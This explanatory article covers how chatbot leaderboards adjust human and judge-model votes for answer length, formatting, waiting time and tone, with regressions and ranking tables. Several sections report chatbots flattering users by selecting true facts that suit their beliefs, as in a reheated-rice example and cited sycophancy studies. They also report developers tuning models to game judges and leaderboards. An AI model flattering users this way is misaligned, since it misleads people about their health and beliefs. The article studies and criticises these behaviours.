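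The weight stays well below 100 percent because the easiest way to avoid false claims is to make no claims at all. Arena's *How to see AI Rankings in Factuality Leaderboards* (2026) also concedes that the checking is "very pedantic", and that people often prefer an informative answer that is 90 percent true to a nearly empty one that is entirely true. Visitors have to switch on the factual ranking, and they cannot change the weight.

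### True answers that mislead

Extracting claims is a kind of rewriting and carries the same risks. But even a perfect list of claims leaves out much of what makes an answer good:

- **Relevance.** An answer about how to cook fresh rice could be entirely true and useless to someone with a pot of old rice.
- **Omissions.** "Reheating rice until it is steaming hot kills living bacteria" is true, but without the toxins it suggests that the rice is safe.
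- **Reasoning.** A list of separate facts does not show whether the conclusion follows from them.
- **Advice.** "Throw it away" is neither true nor false. Arena skips opinions too, such as whether a president is doing a good job.
- **Tone.** A correct answer that insults the user scores the same as a polite one.

In Arena's ranking, votes can still reflect these qualities, along with the biases that come with them. A scorer that saw only the claims would need another source, such as a rubric listing the points a good answer should cover.

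Omissions also let a chatbot flatter someone using only true statements. If the user writes, "I'm sure it's fine if I heat it properly," the chatbot could reply that heat kills living bacteria and that rice chilled quickly is safe to reheat. Both claims would pass the check, and the user would probably eat the rice.

Chandra, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians*, simulated how this could work over a long conversation. In each round, a user says which of two hypotheses seems right. The chatbot has two pieces of evidence, each with a 60 percent chance of favoring the true hypothesis, and mentions one. An impartial chatbot picks at random, so 40 percent of its evidence favors the false hypothesis. A flattering one picks whatever supports the user. If the user leans toward the false hypothesis, the flattering chatbot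 can find accurate evidence for it in $1 - 0.6^2$, or 64 percent, of rounds, so most of what the user hears favors the false hypothesis even though all of it is accurate.

The simulated users updated their beliefs exactly as probability theory requires, but they assumed that the chatbot was impartial. Even when the chatbot selected evidence to please them in only 10 percent of rounds, they reached 99 percent confidence in the false hypothesis significantly more often than with an impartial chatbot. Knowing that the chatbot might flatter them reduced this effect but did not eliminate it. Real conversations are messier than the simulation, so we can't use it to estimate how common the problem is.

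*A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* (Batista and Griffiths, 2026) reports a similar result from an experiment with 557 people. Participants saw the numbers 2-4-6 and tried to guess the rule behind them, which was that all three must be even. A chatbot then gave them more examples. When it used random even numbers, 29.5 percent found the rule. When its examples fit both the rule and the participant's own guess, only 8.4 percent did. Someone who guessed "increases by 2", for instance, might see 8-10-12, which a claim checker would have accepted because it fits the rule. When GPT-5.1 chose the examples without special instructions, 5.9 percent found the rule, and participants' confidence rose about as much as with a deliberately agreeable chatbot.

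An evaluator could test for this kind of flattery by asking about the rice twice, once as a user who is sure it is safe and once as a user who doubts it. If the chatbot mentions the toxins only to the doubter, it is choosing its facts to suit the user, even if every claim in both answers is true.

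## How do leaderboards adjust for length and formatting?

A leaderboard can also correct for scorers' preference for long, well-formatted answers after the scoring is done. This requires only a record of which model won each comparison and how the two answers differed, without any rewriting, special prompts or fact-checking. In 2024, AlpacaEval, a Stanford University benchmark that uses a judge model as its scorer, added such a correction for length.

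### AlpacaEval's length-controlled win rate

AlpacaEval gives each model the same 805 instructions. A judge based on GPT-4 Turbo compares each answer with a baseline answer, also written by GPT-4 Turbo, and estimates the probability that the model's answer is better. The model's win rate is the average of these probabilities, so a model as good as the baseline gets 50 percent.

AlpacaEval's designers did not adjust for length at first, because people in their data had a similar bias toward longer answers. Once AlpacaEval became a public leaderboard, AI developers could raise their scores by making their models wordier, in ways that would probably not have worked on people. In *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval*, Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues (2024) therefore estimated what the win rate would be if the model's answers were the same length as the baseline's.

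Their logistic regression predicts the judge's verdict from three terms. For a model $m$, the baseline $b$ and an instruction $x$, it is

$$P(m \text{ beats } b) = \sigma\Big(\underbrace{\theta_m - \theta_b}_{\text{model}} + \underbrace{\phi_m \tanh\Big(\frac{\ell_m - \ell_b}{s}\Big)}_{\text{length}} + \underbrace{(\psi_m - \psi_b)\,\gamma_x}_{\text{instruction}}\Big)$$

where $\sigma(z) = 1/(1 + e^{-z})$ is the same curve as in the Bradley-Terry model.

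- The model term is the difference in general strength.
- In the length term, $\ell_m$ and $\ell_b$ are the lengths of the two answers, and $s$ is the standard deviation of the length differences. The function tanh makes each further increase matter less, so differences of 1, 2 and 3 standard deviations become 0.76, 0.96 and 0.995. The coefficient $\phi_m$ measures how strongly length affects the verdicts on this model.
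- In the instruction term, $\gamma_x$ represents how hard the instruction is for the baseline. This term removes no bias, but it explains some of the variation between instructions and so makes the other estimates more precise.

After fitting the regression, Dubois and colleagues set the length difference to zero. Since tanh(0) is 0, the length term disappears, and the length-controlled win rate is the average of what remains:

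$$\text{win rate}_{\text{LC}} = 100 \cdot \operatorname{mean}_x\, \sigma\big(\theta_m - \theta_b + (\psi_m - \psi_b)\,\gamma_x\big)$$

Suppose a model is slightly weaker than the baseline, with a model term of −0.3, but its answers are always one standard deviation longer. If $\phi_m$ is 1 and the instruction term is 0, the sum is −0.3 + 0.76 = 0.46, and the model wins 61 percent of the time. Without the length term, the sum is −0.3 and the win rate is 43 percent.

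After the correction, a baseline compared with itself still has a win rate of 50 percent, and swapping the two models in a comparison still turns a win rate of 60 percent into 40. Dubois and colleagues also fit most of the coefficients separately for each model, so adding a new model to the leaderboard doesn't change the older scores.

A developer could exploit the regression by shortening a model's answers whenever the model was likely to do badly. Its losses would then coincide with its short answers, and the regression would attribute the losses to length. To prevent this, a small penalty on large values of $\phi_m$ makes the regression attribute poor results to the model first.

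### Concise and verbose prompts

To test the correction, Dubois and colleagues ran six models with three different prompts. One asked for answers as concise as possible while still including all the necessary information, one was the standard prompt, and one asked for as much detail as possible. The table shows the win rates in percent.

| Model | Concise: raw | Concise: length-controlled | Standard: raw | Standard: length-controlled | Verbose: raw | Verbose: length-controlled |
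|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo | 22.9 | 41.9 | 50.0 | 50.0 | 64.3 | 51.6 |
| Mixtral 8x7B | 13.7 | 23.0 | 18.3 | 23.7 | 24.6 | 23.2 |
| GPT-4 (June 2023) | 9.4 | 21.6 | 15.8 | 30.2 | 23.2 | 33.8 |
| Claude 2.1 | 9.2 | 18.2 | 15.7 | 25.3 | 24.4 | 30.3 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 7.4 | 15.8 | 9.2 | 19.3 | 12.8 | 22.0 |
| Alpaca 7B | 2.0 | 4.5 | 2.6 | 5.9 | 2.9 | 6.8 |

In the raw results, a single sentence in the prompt that made Claude 2.1 more verbose moved it from level with GPT-4 to almost 9 points ahead. After the correction, the verbose Claude 2.1 was level with the standard GPT-4. Relative to the scores, the variation across the three prompts fell from 25 to 10 percent.

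The improvement varied by model. The gap between concise and verbose answers shrank from 41 points to 10 for GPT-4 Turbo and almost disappeared for Mixtral, but it fell only from 14 points to 12 for GPT-4 and grew slightly for the two weakest models. Some of the remaining gap may be deserved, because concise answers can leave out things the user needed.

The correction also brought AlpacaEval's ranking closer to Chatbot Arena's. Across 38 models, the rank correlation rose from 0.94 to 0.98, although the increase could be chance (p = 0.07). Chatbot Arena did not yet adjust for style, so its ranking reflected any preference its voters had for longer answers. The closer match suggests that AlpacaEval's judge model had favored length more than Arena voters did. It is weaker evidence that a ranking should give no credit for length.

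Models with short answers gained the most from length control. GPT-4, whose answers were just over half as long as the baseline's, climbed 20 places. Open-source models trained on human feedback lost the most, which fits the suspicion that some developers had been exploiting the judge's bias toward longer answers. Researchers later found ways to inflate the length-controlled win rate too.

### Matching the lengths instead

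A regression has to use verdicts on answers of unequal length to estimate what the verdicts would be at equal length. *Explaining Length Bias in LLM-Based Preference Evaluations* (2024) proposes a more direct method, AdapAlpaca, which compares each answer with a reference answer of about the same length. In one of its examples of the problem with a fixed baseline, GPT-4 gave a needlessly long answer to a simple question, and the judge preferred it to the baseline's shorter one.

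The researchers tested both methods on three sets of GPT-4 answers, one concise, one detailed and one meant to be of higher quality. People also judged the answers, first against AlpacaEval's usual baseline and then against the length-matched references. The figures are win rates in percent.

| GPT-4's answers | People, usual baseline | Judge, usual baseline | Length-controlled | People, matched length | Judge, matched length |
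|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Concise | 10.8 | 16.0 | 35.2 | 29.6 | 28.4 |
| Detailed | 61.6 | 65.8 | 54.1 | 56.0 | 55.4 |
| Higher quality | 66.7 | 70.2 | 49.4 | 58.9 | 57.8 |

Against the usual baseline, the length-controlled figures are the furthest from people's verdicts, by up to 24 points. This is an unfair test of the regression, because it predicts verdicts on answers of equal length and those people judged answers of unequal length. People's verdicts on pairs matched for length are a better standard. The length-controlled win rate still differs from them by 5.6 points for the concise answers and 9.5 for the higher-quality ones, while the judge with matched lengths is always within about a point.

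The 9.5-point miss probably occurs because the regression wrongly attributes part of the improvement to length, which can happen if answers written to be better also tend to be longer.

The table also complicates the idea that judge models like length more than people do. From the concise to the detailed answers, the win rate against the usual baseline rose by 51 points when people judged and by 50 when the model did. The people in this test may have preferred the longer answers for their length or for their content.

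Matching has drawbacks too, because it requires reference answers of several lengths for every instruction. It also compares long answers only with other long answers, so if a model writes 400 words where one sentence would do, its answer is judged against one that is also too long.

AlpacaEval is probably of little use for ranking today's leading models. Its baseline dates from 2023, and if current models beat it on nearly every instruction, their win rates do little to distinguish them. The regression has stayed in use longer because Chatbot Arena adapted it to human votes.

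### The regression behind style control

Li and colleagues introduced style control to Chatbot Arena in August 2024. They wanted to know why GPT-4o mini, a small, cheap model, ranked so high and why Claude ranked lower than many users' experience suggested.

They added four measures of style to the Bradley-Terry regression. These are an answer's length in tokens (the words and pieces of words that a language model processes) and its numbers of headers, bold passages and list elements. The probability that the answer on the left wins becomes

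$$P(\text{left wins}) = \sigma\Big(\beta_{\text{left}} - \beta_{\text{right}} + \sum_{k=1}^{4} \gamma_k z_k\Big)$$

Each $\beta$ is a model's strength, as before, and each $\gamma_k$ measures how much voters favor one feature of style. The feature itself is a proportional difference between answers A and B:

$$z_k = \text{normalize}\left(\frac{A_k - B_k}{A_k + B_k}\right)$$

Dividing by the sum keeps small differences between long answers from counting too much. A difference of 20 tokens gives a fraction of 20/1020, or 0.02, for answers of 500 and 520 tokens. For answers of 20 and 40 tokens, where one is twice as long as the other, it gives 20/60, or 0.33. The formula is cruder for headings because, taken literally, it gives 1 whenever one answer has headings and the other has none, whether the difference is one heading or ten.

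The regression estimates the strengths and style coefficients together by finding the values that make the recorded votes most probable. The adjusted ranking uses only the strengths. This is equivalent to AlpacaEval's final step, because when two answers have the same style, $z_k = 0$ for every feature and the prediction depends only on the strengths.

A regression can separate a model's strength from its style even if the model usually writes the same way, but it needs some variation in style. If the effusive model in the rice example wrote answers three times as long as the terse model's in every comparison, its 60 percent win rate could come from better answers, from length or from both, and no calculation could separate the two effects.

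The separation depends on comparisons in which the usually terse model gives the longer answer. Suppose the effusive model wins 60 percent of the time when its answer is three times as long. The result then depends on how often it wins when the terse model's answer is three times as long.

| Effusive model's win rate when its answer is shorter | Estimated gap in strength | Estimated effect of length | Adjusted win rate |
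|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | 0 | 0.4 | 50% |
| 50% | 0.2 | 0.2 | 55% |
| 60% | 0.4 | 0 | 60% |

In the first row, voters pick the longer answer, whoever wrote it, and the two models come out equal. In the last row, length makes no difference, and the effusive model keeps its whole lead.

Chatbot Arena has many models and a very large number of votes, but it estimates one length coefficient for all models, while AlpacaEval estimates one for each. If voters like long answers from a model that uses the length well and dislike them from one that pads, a shared coefficient will undercorrect one model and overcorrect the other.

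### What the adjustment did in 2024

The original version of the announcement, LMSYS's *Does style matter?*, gives the coefficients for three versions of the regression.

| Features in the regression | Length | Lists | Headers | Bold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Length and formatting | 0.249 | 0.031 | 0.024 | 0.019 |
| Formatting only | – | 0.111 | 0.044 | 0.056 |
| Length only | 0.267 | – | – | – |

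Length matters far more than the rest. For two equally strong models whose answers differ only in length, an answer one unit higher on the length feature wins with probability

$$\frac{1}{1 + e^{-0.249}} \approx 0.56$$

An answer one unit higher on all four features wins about 58 percent of the time.

LMSYS does not define the "normalize" step, which determines what one unit is, but the coefficient for length strongly suggests that the step rescales the fractions. The fraction for length can reach 1 only if the other answer is empty, so without rescaling, a coefficient of 0.249 would mean that an answer beats a blank one just 56 percent of the time, which is absurd. The step presumably divides each fraction by its standard deviation, the usual way to make coefficients comparable. One unit would then be a typical difference between two answers.

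If that standard deviation were 0.3, for example, one unit would mean an answer nearly twice as long as its rival. Answer B is three times as long as Answer A, so its fraction is 0.5, or 1.67 units. Its length alone would give it a 60 percent chance of winning, which would explain the effusive model's entire lead.

The adjustment changed many ranks. The table shows a selection for all questions, and in the last column for a subset of hard ones.

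| Model | Unadjusted | Length only | Formatting only | Both | Hard questions, unadjusted → both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT-4o (latest) | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 → 1 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 6 | 5 | 4 | 4 | 2 → 1 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 6 | 6 | 4 | 6 | 4 → 3 |
| GPT-4o mini | 6 | 8 | 11 | 11 | 4 → 11 |
| Grok-2 mini | 6 | 15 | 15 | 18 | 5 → 13 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 16 | 14 | 8 | 10 | 14 → 7 |

Four of these models shared sixth place before the adjustment, so a small change in score could move a model several ranks. Even so, the changes for the two "mini" models and Claude 3 Opus are large, and their direction is consistent with users' complaints.

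For GPT-4o mini and Claude 3 Opus, adjusting for formatting alone changed the rank more than adjusting for length alone, even though length has by far the largest coefficient. One reason is that heavily formatted answers tend to be long, so when the regression leaves length out, the formatting coefficients include some of its effect. The coefficient for lists, for example, rises from 0.031 to 0.111. The other reason is that a model's adjustment depends on both the size of the coefficient and how much the model differs from its rivals on that feature. A model that writes answers of average length but puts headings and bold type in all of them could lose more from the formatting terms than from the length term.

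The regression can overcorrect. Li and colleagues point out that a step-by-step explanation may make an answer to a reasoning question both longer and better, and the regression cannot separate this added length from padding. They planned randomized trials to measure the effect of length and formatting more directly.

### Style control since then

Arena treats the adjusted and unadjusted rankings as answers to different questions. In an interview for Latent Space's *In the Arena*, Angelopoulos explained that some people want to know which model would be better if the answers were equally long, while others don't care. He did not want to impose the judgment that style is unimportant. He also said that the same regression could adjust for a model's price or size, to show which models do well for what they cost. He cautioned that the correction is formally valid only under conditions that can't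 always be verified.

Six of the ten leaderboards in Arena's public data, those for web development and for generating or editing images and video, have only one version. Counts of headings and bold passages would mean little for a picture.

The adjusted version later became the default, but Arena does not seem to have recorded when. When the site relaunched in 2025 as a company called LMArena, the company mentioned style control as a feature but did not call it the default. According to Arena's *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation*, the company has logged changes to its methods only since July 2025. Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog* has no entry for the switch, so it probably happened before that July.

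The text ranking on the site also appears to be the adjusted one. In *Text style control is out of sync*, the user andreferretti reported that a model in the site's top ten was missing from the public dataset, and a maintainer updated the data by hand.

Arena made the opposite change to its Search leaderboard, which opened on August 6, 2025. On August 26, it announced that the leaderboard would default to the ordinary Bradley-Terry model, without style control, because style had different effects in search than in ordinary chat and the company wanted to study them first. Citations may explain part of the difference. Miroyan found that the number of citations influences votes on search answers, and the four original style features don't include it. As of late October 2026, the changelog records no return to style control as the default for Search.

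The features in the standard adjustment seem to have changed little in its first year. LMArena released 140,000 conversations from April to July 2025, along with token and formatting counts for use in style control, according to its *A Deep Dive into Recent Arena Data*. The style coefficients were fairly stable over those months. The current Arena FAQ says that the site uses extra features for style control but does not list them, so it is unclear whether they include the emoji and sentiment measures that Chen and colleagues added.

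In May 2026, Arena added terms for two biases unrelated to style. It had begun turning a tenth of its one-on-one chats into comparisons between two randomly chosen models. In these comparisons, voters favored the answer on the left and models from the same company as the one that had written the earlier replies. LMArena had noticed something similar in 2025, when Gemini models did better in conversations where the preceding reply also came from a Gemini model. The new terms adjust for both biases in the same way that the length term adjusts for length. They apply to the text, vision, search and document leaderboards, so even the Search ranking no longer uses a plain Bradley-Terry model.

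Anyone can experiment with these adjustments because Arena-Rank, the package that computes the rankings, is open source and includes an example that produces the style-controlled leaderboard. But LMArena publishes only part of its votes, so outsiders can check the method more easily than the exact scores.

The adjustment could easily decide who leads today. On the text leaderboard that Arena (2026) published on November 22, based on 9.2 million votes, the first model had 1,527 points and the tenth 1,501. On a chess-style scale, where a lead of 400 points means odds of ten to one, the length coefficient from 2024 is worth

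$$\frac{400 \times 0.249}{\ln 10} \approx 43 \text{ points}$$

If that coefficient still held, a model whose answers averaged 0.6 units longer than its rivals' would gain 26 points in an unadjusted ranking, equal to the gap between first and tenth place.

### Adjusting for waiting time

SEAL Showdown, a competing leaderboard described in Scale AI's *SEAL Showdown Technical Report* (2025), also adjusts for how long each answer took to load. In its own chat application, Scale occasionally shows users a second answer next to the one from the model they are talking to. Without seeing the models' names, users choose the left answer, the right answer, "both good" or "both bad".

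Length was strongly associated with these choices. The answer on the left won 20 percent of the time when it was 2,000 tokens shorter than the other, and 67 percent of the time when it was 2,000 tokens longer.

Scale's regression has the same form as Arena's, but its features are the differences between the two answers in token count, total number of formatting elements, and loading time. Unlike Arena, Scale doesn't divide the token difference by the total, so 20 extra tokens count equally whether the other answer has 20 tokens or 500. The regression also adjusts for any advantage a model gets from already being part of the conversation. The table shows how each adjustment changed the ranks of some models in September 2025.

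| Model | Unadjusted | Loading time only | Length only | Formatting only | All three |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 1 | 2 | 4 | 1 | 4 |
| GPT-5 Chat | 2 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 2 | 4 | 1 | 3 | 2 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 with extended thinking | 2 | 7 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 5 | 3 | 10 | 3 | 8 |
| o3 | 9 | 11 | 10 | 5 | 9 |

The two Gemini models wrote the longest answers and lost the most from the length adjustment. Something similar happened to GPT-4o mini on Chatbot Arena, although formatting mattered more there.

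More surprisingly, users preferred answers that took longer to load. Scale AI suggests that people may take a long wait as a sign of careful thought. If so, the preference resembles a liking for headings, and there is a good case for removing it. But a model that reasons before it answers is slower and may also answer better. On hard questions, the versions of Claude with extended thinking beat the versions without it. Adjusting for loading time could remove some of the credit for that improvement, and it moved the thinking version of Claude Opus 4.1 from second place to seventh. Hard questions were rare on Showdown, so this probably affected few votes there, but the adjustment could do more harm on a leaderboard for mathematics or programming.

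The case for adjusting is stronger for o3, because part of its low rank reflected how the model was connected to Scale's application. When Scale called OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini through their API, they often returned plain text, while most of their rivals returned formatted text that the application displayed with headings and lists. Scale showed the answers as it received them. Adjusting for formatting alone moved o3 from ninth place to fifth.

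## Can statistical adjustment also remove friendliness and flattery?

A program can count an answer's tokens and headings, but judging how friendly the answer sounds requires reading it. In April 2025, Chatbot Arena tried using a language model to do this. Chen and colleagues had noticed that newer models wrote more emotionally than older ones and wanted to know whether this helped the newer models win votes. Their method, sentiment control, adds tone and emojis to the style-control regression.

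### Sentiment control

Gemini 2.0 Flash gave the chatbot's side of each conversation one of five labels. "Very positive" meant extremely enthusiastic or very cheerful, "positive" meant friendly and supportive, "neutral" meant calm and factual, "negative" meant slightly dismissive or mildly critical, and "very negative" meant angry, sarcastic or strongly dismissive. Gemini's instructions were to ignore the user's messages and judge how the chatbot expressed itself, not whether the topic was happy.

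The table shows the coefficients from two versions of the regression. A positive coefficient means that the feature went with winning votes.

| Feature | All features | Tone and emojis only |
|---|---|---|
| Length | 0.2381 | – |
| Headers | 0.0290 | – |
| Lists | 0.0201 | – |
| Bold | 0.0135 | – |
| Emoji count | −0.0039 | −0.0048 |
| Very positive | 0.0285 | 0.0419 |
| Positive | 0.0146 | 0.0262 |
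| Neutral | −0.0258 | −0.0463 |
| Negative | −0.0428 | −0.0516 |
| Very negative | −0.0034 | 0.0008 |

Voters favored cheerful answers over neutral ones, but emojis by themselves did not help. Length remained the strongest feature by far, with a coefficient about eight times that of a very positive tone. After the full adjustment, Grok-3 and an experimental version of Llama 4 Maverick fell in the ranking, and the more subdued Claude 3.7 rose.

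Chen and colleagues also calculated how often answers in one tone beat answers in another. Each cell gives the percentage of wins for the row's tone against the column's tone.

| Tone of the answer | Very negative | Negative | Neutral | Positive | Very positive |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Very negative | – | 65 | 54 | 40 | 43 |
| Negative | 35 | – | 36 | 29 | 22 |
| Neutral | 46 | 64 | – | 41 | 36 |
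| Positive | 60 | 71 | 59 | – | 45 |
| Very positive | 57 | 78 | 64 | 55 | – |

These are raw win rates, and the effect of tone estimated by the regression is much smaller. The post does not define the unit for the tone coefficients. If each label counts as one unit, a very positive answer has an advantage of 0.0285 + 0.0258, or about 0.054, and would win 51 percent of the time against a neutral answer from an equally strong model. If each label counts as three units, it would win 54 percent of the time. Leaving length and formatting out of the regression raises these figures only to 52 and 57 percent. The raw win rate of 64 percent is therefore probably due mostly to which models wrote the enthusiastic answers. If those models were also newer and stronger, their answers would have won often in any tone.

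The success of very negative answers is more surprising. Chen and colleagues suggest that some users ask for abuse, with prompts such as "Roast me", and reward a chatbot that plays along. But the sample answer they print for this label doesn't fit that explanation. A user asks when Egypt was transported across the Golden Gate Bridge for the second time, and the chatbot replies, rudely but correctly, that this never happened and that the question is nonsense.

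The sample answer for "negative" scolds the user for giving an unnecessary detail, then wrongly concludes in a simple puzzle that a girl has seven sisters when she has one. That answer deserves to lose whatever its tone. If answers with a negative tone are wrong more often than others, the coefficient for that tone includes part of the penalty for being wrong. Chen and colleagues acknowledge this kind of problem, describing their analysis as observational and saying that a positive tone may go together with better answers.

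They also wrote that Arena would soon add sentiment control to every category of the leaderboard, but it is unclear whether it did. Arena's changelog, which covers July 2025 to late October 2026, has no entry about sentiment, tone or emojis. Arena's *How It Works* lists sentiment control among the company's research analyses, but it lists style control there too, so this doesn't settle the question. In July 2026, an Arena help page listed tone, formatting and length as kinds of presentation that might win votes for incorrect answers, but it did not say that the ranking adjusts for tone. The simplest reading is that sentiment control remained a one-time analysis, although Arena could have added it before the changelog began.

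### Llama 4 Maverick

The experimental version of Llama 4 Maverick was already notorious by then. On April 8, 2025, LMArena said Meta should have made it clearer that the model was customized "to optimize for human preference", according to Willison (2025), a programmer who reproduced the statement on a personal blog. LMArena also released more than 2,000 of the model's comparisons for public review. Meta's launch announcement, which Willison also quoted, had advertised a Chatbot Arena score of 1417 for an "experimental chat version", which was different from the version the public could download.

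According to *Meta's Llama 4 models show promise on standard tests* (The Decoder, 2025), the customized version of Maverick wrote long, heavily formatted answers with frequent emoticons in the released comparisons. It ranked second without style control and fifth with it. The standard version, which LMArena added a few days later, ranked 32nd.

So style control lowered the customized version by three places, while the standard version was thirty places below it. The ranks exaggerate the difference, because many models had similar scores. The scores are also hard to compare. The customized version had 1,307 points in the adjusted ranking, 110 fewer than Meta had advertised. But since it fell only three places, other models' adjusted scores must have been lower as well.

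If the two versions had differed only in presentation, a complete adjustment would have put them close together. So either the customized version also gave better answers, or voters liked something about it that counts of tokens and formatting do not measure. The coefficients from sentiment control suggest that tone, the obvious candidate, was worth little. On Arena's scale, a model that is always very positive would gain 9 points over one that is always neutral if each label counts as one unit, and 28 points if each counts as three. The emoticons probably contributed even less.

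Under Arena's policy of April 2026, a company that wants a score published before a model's general release must confirm in writing that the tested version is identical to the one it will release. If the two differ, Arena removes the model until it can be retested. Companies may still test several anonymous variants and release whichever they like. LMArena's *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* defends this practice. It calculates that picking the best of 50 variants after 3,000 votes raises a score by only about 11 points through luck, and that this gain disappears as new votes come in.

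That calculation does not cover a variant that wins because it is friendlier. New voters would presumably like the friendliness too, so its advantage would last. LMArena says that any sizable gain must come from "substantial model improvements", but people disagree about whether a friendlier tone is an improvement.

### Is style a confounder or a mediator?

Statisticians distinguish two reasons why a feature such as length might be associated with winning. One is that the feature is a confounder, an outside factor that is connected to which model is competing and also affects the vote. Suppose a site showed model A on the left more often than model B, and voters tended to pick the left answer. Model A would win extra votes that had nothing to do with its answers, and adjusting for position would correct the error.

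A mediator is a step between a cause and its effect. If model A writes long answers and voters like long answers, length is one of the ways in which A wins:

$$\text{model} \longrightarrow \text{length} \longrightarrow \text{vote}$$

Li and colleagues call length a confounder in their account of style control. Dubois and colleagues call it a mediator when explaining AlpacaEval's correction, although they sometimes also use "confounder". "Mediator" is more accurate for both length and tone, because a model produces them after the site has chosen it to answer.

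The difference matters because nobody thinks a model deserves credit for having its answer shown on the left, but the model does produce the answer's length and tone. When style is a mediator, the unadjusted win rate measures the model's total effect on votes. The adjusted win rate estimates the effect that would remain if both answers had the same style, which statisticians call a controlled direct effect. Dubois and colleagues list as a limitation that their method assumes the reader wants to compare answers as if they were equally long.

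Some readers do not want style removed. *Estimating Consumer Preferences for LLMs* (Caoui, 2025) uses Chatbot Arena votes to estimate how much value people get from chatbots, and counts tone and formatting as part of that value. For practical guidance, features such as tone, readability and formatting accounted for roughly 44 to 47 percent of the increase in value between July 2024 and July 2025. For coding, 71 percent of the increase came from more capable models. An economist who removed style from these estimates would discard something users had shown they wanted.

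But votes measure what users like, which is not always what is good for them. Caoui finds that voters strongly dislike tentative answers. By this measure, a chatbot becomes more valuable when it drops a justified "may" from its food safety advice, even though the change could lead to someone getting ill.

### Too much correction or too little

Suppose model A wins 65 percent of its comparisons with model B, A's answers are always two units longer, and the regression puts the value of each unit at 0.25. A win rate of 65 percent corresponds to a total advantage of

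$$\ln\left(\frac{0.65}{0.35}\right) \approx 0.62$$

Length accounts for 2 × 0.25 = 0.50 of this, which leaves 0.12. The adjusted win rate is therefore

$$\frac{1}{1 + e^{-0.12}} \approx 53\%$$

Whether 53 percent fairly estimates A's substance depends on what the extra length contains and how much voters really reward it. The table gives the result a perfectly informed analyst would reach in five cases.

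| A's extra length | Credit to remove | Win rate on substance |
|---|---|---|
| Padding that earns 0.25 per unit | 0.50 | 53% |
| Half padding, half needed content | 0.25 | 59% |
| Needed content only | 0 | 65% |
| Padding that earns 0.40 per unit | 0.80 | 45% |
| Padding that earns 0.10 per unit | 0.20 | 60% |

Style control gives 53 percent in every case because it uses only the votes and the lengths. If the extra length is instructions the user needed, the adjustment removes 12 points that A deserved. If A's padding is unusually persuasive, perhaps because it sounds expert, the adjustment removes too little, and A appears slightly better than B when it is worse.

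The last row shows that the adjustment can even be too harsh on padding. On a site where longer answers usually contain more useful information, the coefficient of 0.25 includes credit for that information. The adjustment deducts that credit even from a model that adds only empty words and so never received it.

Liu (2026) analyzed about 98,000 Chatbot Arena votes with a regression that included features of the text but not the strengths of the models. The coefficient for word count fell from 0.58 to 0.14 in comparisons between evenly matched models. Much of the apparent benefit of length had come from stronger models writing longer answers. Arena's regression avoids this mistake by estimating each model's strength at the same time. But its length coefficient will still include some of the effect of quality if a model's longer answers also tend to be its better ones.

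Liu argues that formatting decides the winner when two leading models are about equally good. In close contests, Liu's style features ranked a winning answer above a losing one 58.5 percent of the time, compared with 53 percent for the models' overall win rates. This is good evidence that style helps predict votes, but it does not show why. Two models can be equally good on average while one answers a particular question better, and the better answer may also be better organized.

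### Agreement in a neutral tone

A more basic weakness of adjusting for tone is that it can miss flattery delivered in a neutral tone. Suppose a user writes, "I'm sure it's fine if I heat it properly," and a chatbot replies, "Yes. Reheating the rice until it is steaming hot kills the bacteria, so it is safe to eat." This reply is sycophantic, but it is also calm and factual, so Gemini would presumably label it neutral. To recognize that the reply agrees with the user, Gemini would have to compare it with the user's message, which the prompt tells it to ignore.

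Suppose a rival model writes equally long answers in the same neutral tone but corrects the user. Every style difference in the regression is then zero, so if voters prefer the agreeable model 60 percent of the time, its adjusted win rate is also 60 percent.

The adjustment can even make matters worse. Suppose the honest model corrects the user warmly, saying that it is a shame to waste food and great that they asked, but that they should throw the rice away. If this answer is labeled "very positive", as it might be, the regression attributes an advantage of about 0.054 to its tone and raises the agreeable model's score to compensate. With each label counted as one unit, the agreeable model's win rate rises from 60 to 61 percent.

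Tone labels may accidentally capture some agreement. If chatbots usually sound cheerful when they agree, the coefficient for a positive tone includes some of the credit that voters give for agreement. The adjustment then takes that credit from every cheerful answer, including those that correct the user, but not from answers that agree calmly. Gemini might also label some corrections "negative" because they are mildly critical, and the adjustment would then return some of the votes that honest models lose. It would also return votes to the chatbot that scolded its user and got the puzzle wrong.

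How often Chatbot Arena voters reward agreement is unknown. In experiments by Cheng and colleagues, people gave higher ratings to responses that took their side, and friendliness mattered less. Liu found that a "sycophancy score" included in the regression did not predict wins (p = 0.72), and takes this as evidence that flattery does not help on Chatbot Arena. But the regression did not account for what the answers meant, so the score could detect flattering phrases at most. Many questions also contain no opinion to agree with, which would dilute any effect averaged over all votes.

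### Adjusting for agreement

The obvious remedy is to add agreement to the regression. A language model would read the user's message as well as both answers, and set $a = 1$ for an answer that endorses a belief the user expressed and $a = 0$ for one that does not. The probability that A beats B would become

$$P(A \text{ beats } B) = \sigma\Big(\beta_A - \beta_B + \sum_k \gamma_k z_k + \delta\,(a_A - a_B)\Big)$$

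where $\delta$ measures how much voters reward agreement and the other terms are the same as in style control.

Only comparisons in which exactly one answer agrees with the user are of much use for estimating $\delta$. Measuring voters' preference to within one percentage point would take about 9,600 of these. If one comparison in fifty qualified, Arena would need about 480,000 votes, which it could easily collect.

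The harder problem is that users are often right. A model that says "yes" to a user who correctly believes that old rice is dangerous has done nothing wrong, but this adjustment would lower its score. Fein and colleagues had the same problem when they tried to remove agreement from reward models. The analyst could use separate terms for agreeing with true and false beliefs, but someone would first have to find out which beliefs are true. The analyst could then count the false answer as a loss and would not need to estimate $\delta$.

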